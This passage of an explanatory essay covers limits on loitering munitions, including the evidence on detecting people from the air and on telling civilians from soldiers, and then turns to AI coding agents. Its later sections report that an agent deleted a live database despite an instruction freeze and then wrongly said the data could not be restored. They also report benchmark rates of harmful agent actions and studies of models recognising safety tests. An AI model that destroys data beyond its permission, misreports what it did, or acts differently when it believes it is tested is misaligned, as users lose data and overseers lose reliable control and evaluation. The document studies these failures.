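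Suppose the camera can never detect 4% of forbidden segments and misses about 1% of the others at random on each look. It then misses about 5% with one look and 4% with five, so the extra looks help little. They can also cause more false stops. If the taxi stops after an alarm on any of five looks, and false alarms are independent, it stops on about 9.6% of permitted segments instead of 2%, or about 950 false stops instead of 198.

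Requiring several alarms before the machine stops reduces random false alarms, but a rock that resembles a person will still resemble one in the next frame. Adding a different type of sensor helps more. For example, a road thermometer can warn of possible ice when a camera shows only dark tarmac. However, heavy snow can impair a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

Tests can hide this problem by treating similar frames as separate evidence. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested a small detector on aerial thermal images. When the test images came from the same recordings as the training images, the detector found 32.7% of the people. When the researchers kept whole recordings out of the training set and tested on those, it found 12.3%. They warn that other differences between the two tests may explain part of the gap, but someone who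 chose a detector by the higher figure could find that it misses many more people than expected.

### Finding people from the air

The hardest zone to recognise is a temporary concentration of civilians, such as a column of refugees. Permanent towns are easier, and most are already on a map. *Recognition of Urbanized Areas in UAV-Derived Very-High-Resolution Visible-Light Imagery* (Puniach, Gruszczyński and colleagues, 2026) reports that neural networks distinguished built-up areas from other ground in drone images with about 96% accuracy. But the images, like a map, don't show whether anyone still lives there.

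Venkat and Anjali's study on finding missing hikers gives some of the best recent evidence on detecting people in open country. They compared their own detector with YOLO11n, a widely used one. On thermal images from recordings kept out of training, YOLO11n found 54.5% of people, with 0.14 false alarms per image. Thermal cameras work at night, so these figures are also a rough guide to performance in the dark.

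The researchers tested YOLO11n on colour photographs from mountain searches. They set its threshold at one location to allow 0.5 false alarms per image, then used the same threshold at 15 others. The model found 45% of the people at those 15 locations, but with 0.87 false alarms per image. In an earlier run, the false alarms were more than three times the target. Sending the 16 most promising image patches to a larger model on the ground raised the share of people found to about 54%. At two images a second, this two-model setup would still produce about 77 false detections a minute, though many would probably be repeat detections of the same bush or boulder.

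They then flew a drone over a trail that neither detector had seen. From 117 metres up, the best version of YOLO11n ranked a walking person in red among its 16 strongest candidates in 92% of samples. For a motionless person in earth-coloured clothes, at heights of 60 to 117 metres, that share was between 0 and 7.5%. A bright vest raised the share to 95% or more at the two lower heights. The test covered one site and one or two people, so the exact percentages mean little. But people hiding from an air attack are likely to keep still and avoid bright clothes.

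A sensor that often misses people provides very little evidence that an area is empty. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a family is resting under trees beside a depot, and the detector would find them 7.5% of the time. If it finds nobody, and false alarms are ignored, the chance that they are there is

(0.1 × 0.925) ÷ (0.1 × 0.925 + 0.9) ≈ 9.3%.

The search has barely changed the odds. A detector that found the family 90% of the time would reduce the chance to about 1%.

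Such detectors exist for forests, but they work slowly. *Airborne optical sectioning* combines many thermal images taken along a flight path so that leaves blur out and warm bodies on the ground remain. Venkat and Anjali cite earlier field trials by David Schedl and colleagues, in which a drone using this method found 38 of 42 hidden people with one false alert. *Under-Canopy Terrain Reconstruction in Dense Forests* (2026) reports that the method made 52 correct detections and two false ones on a set of forest scenes. But Schedl's drone flew at about 35 metres and 1 metre a second, and the method needs people to stay still and be warmer than their surroundings. It would therefore suit a family resting under trees better than a column walking through them, and a loitering munition flies far too fast to use it.

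Other sensors have limits too. *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026) found that the laser scanner it tested penetrated leaves too poorly to detect objects reliably, but that combining thermal and ordinary images helped when contrast was low. Thermal cameras can see through some smoke, but armies also make smoke that blocks infrared light. Walls and ordinary window glass also block infrared, so a thermal camera above a house can't count the people inside. A warm roof may suggest that somebody is home, but people may also be inside a house with a cold roof.

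A human watching the video would not solve the problem either. *Psych-Occlusion* (2024) reports that people searching for someone in aerial pictures also did worse as distance and cover increased. But an operator can use other information, such as a phone call from an aid agency about families sheltering in a school.

### A person or a civilian?

Detecting a person doesn't show whether that person is a civilian. Soldiers may wear civilian coats in winter, and civilians may carry rifles to protect livestock. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in fighting, and soldiers gain it if they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. These facts depend on conduct and intention, which an image may not show. In case of doubt, Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian.

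Classification is especially dangerous in a crowd where civilians far outnumber soldiers. Suppose 1,000 refugees and ten soldiers are on a road, and software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It labels 50 refugees and nine or ten soldiers as soldiers, so about five in six of the people it labels as soldiers are civilians. If there were 1,000 soldiers and ten refugees, only about one in 1,900 would be.

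A zone limit can avoid this judgement by treating every detected person as a civilian. The machine then needs only to find people, which is itself difficult. The drawback is that enemy soldiers standing around a tank would protect it from attack. For a weapon that nobody can recall, this is worth accepting in most places, because the alternative relies on software to recognise a legal status that trained soldiers often get wrong. The rule still fails to protect people the sensors can't detect, such as a civilian driver in the cab of a truck.

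### Test systems and live systems

Software agents face a similar problem. A coding agent may be allowed to delete a database table in a *test system*, where engineers try out changes, but not in the *live system* that customers use. Engineers make the two alike, so the agent may have only a name or a configuration file to tell them apart.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to make changes without permission. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then reported that he could not restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

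Separating access to test and live systems is a much better limit than an instruction, because an agent without the password for the live database can't delete it, even if it mistakes the live system for the test one. Engineers create this boundary, so the agent doesn't have to recognise it, but nobody can fence off a moving crowd in the same way.

Many organisations still do not block agents from live systems. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had let their agents run commands without approval because the interruptions slowed them down. Their computers also held passwords for live databases, and two of the agents deleted tables on live systems. The tables were temporary and the developers had meant to rebuild them, so no data was lost, but nothing would have stopped the agents from deleting something important.

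Closing the boundary causes delays. In *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026), an agent had wide access to the test system, but a person had to run each of its queries on the live database. Some faults appeared only under live traffic, and a brief fault could disappear before the person ran the query. Letting the agent run read-only queries itself would avoid much of this delay, but it could expose private data.

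When the boundary is open, agents often ignore signs of where they are. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 716 tasks in sealed-off copies of software projects. In 241 of these tasks, the request was reasonable, but something in the project, such as a comment or a settings file, showed that carrying it out directly would be unsafe. A typical request is to reset a database, which can be routine in a test system but disastrous in a live one. The models took a harmful action in 82.5% of runs of these tasks, excluding runs where they failed at the task or refused it needlessly. The rate was 63.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 66.5% for GPT-5.4.

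These results don't show whether models overlooked the warning or read it and continued, but a warning in a file is a weak limit either way. In some harmful runs, a model recognised the danger only after doing the damage.

### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Researchers have more directly measured a related ability, telling safety tests from real use, because a model that recognises a test might behave better in it. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that the best of nine models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use with an AUROC of 0.83, or 0.95 for tasks where the model acted as an agent.

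*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, September 2026) gives newer figures. It tested 12 models on 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, with several questions about where each record came from. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, which means that 89% of the time Opus would rate a random test record as more likely to be a test than a random record of real use. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Their developers have since released stronger models, which probably do better still.

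The scores partly reflect writing style. The models tended to judge conversations written by Claude models as more real, whichever model was judging, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in their judgements of real conversations. The models were also answering a direct question, so the results show what they can do when prompted, not how often they consider the question during a task. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six models made no apparent mention of a test in more than 93% of their answers, although their internal activity distinguished tests from real use.

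The opposite mistake may be more dangerous. If an agent with access to a live system wrongly concludes that it is in a test, it may also conclude that deleting a database has no consequences. Developers can make tests more realistic, but *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that some high-stakes tasks may reveal to a model that it is being tested, because people probably don't yet use models for them. The first time somebody gives a model such a task for real, the model could reasonably mistake it for a test.
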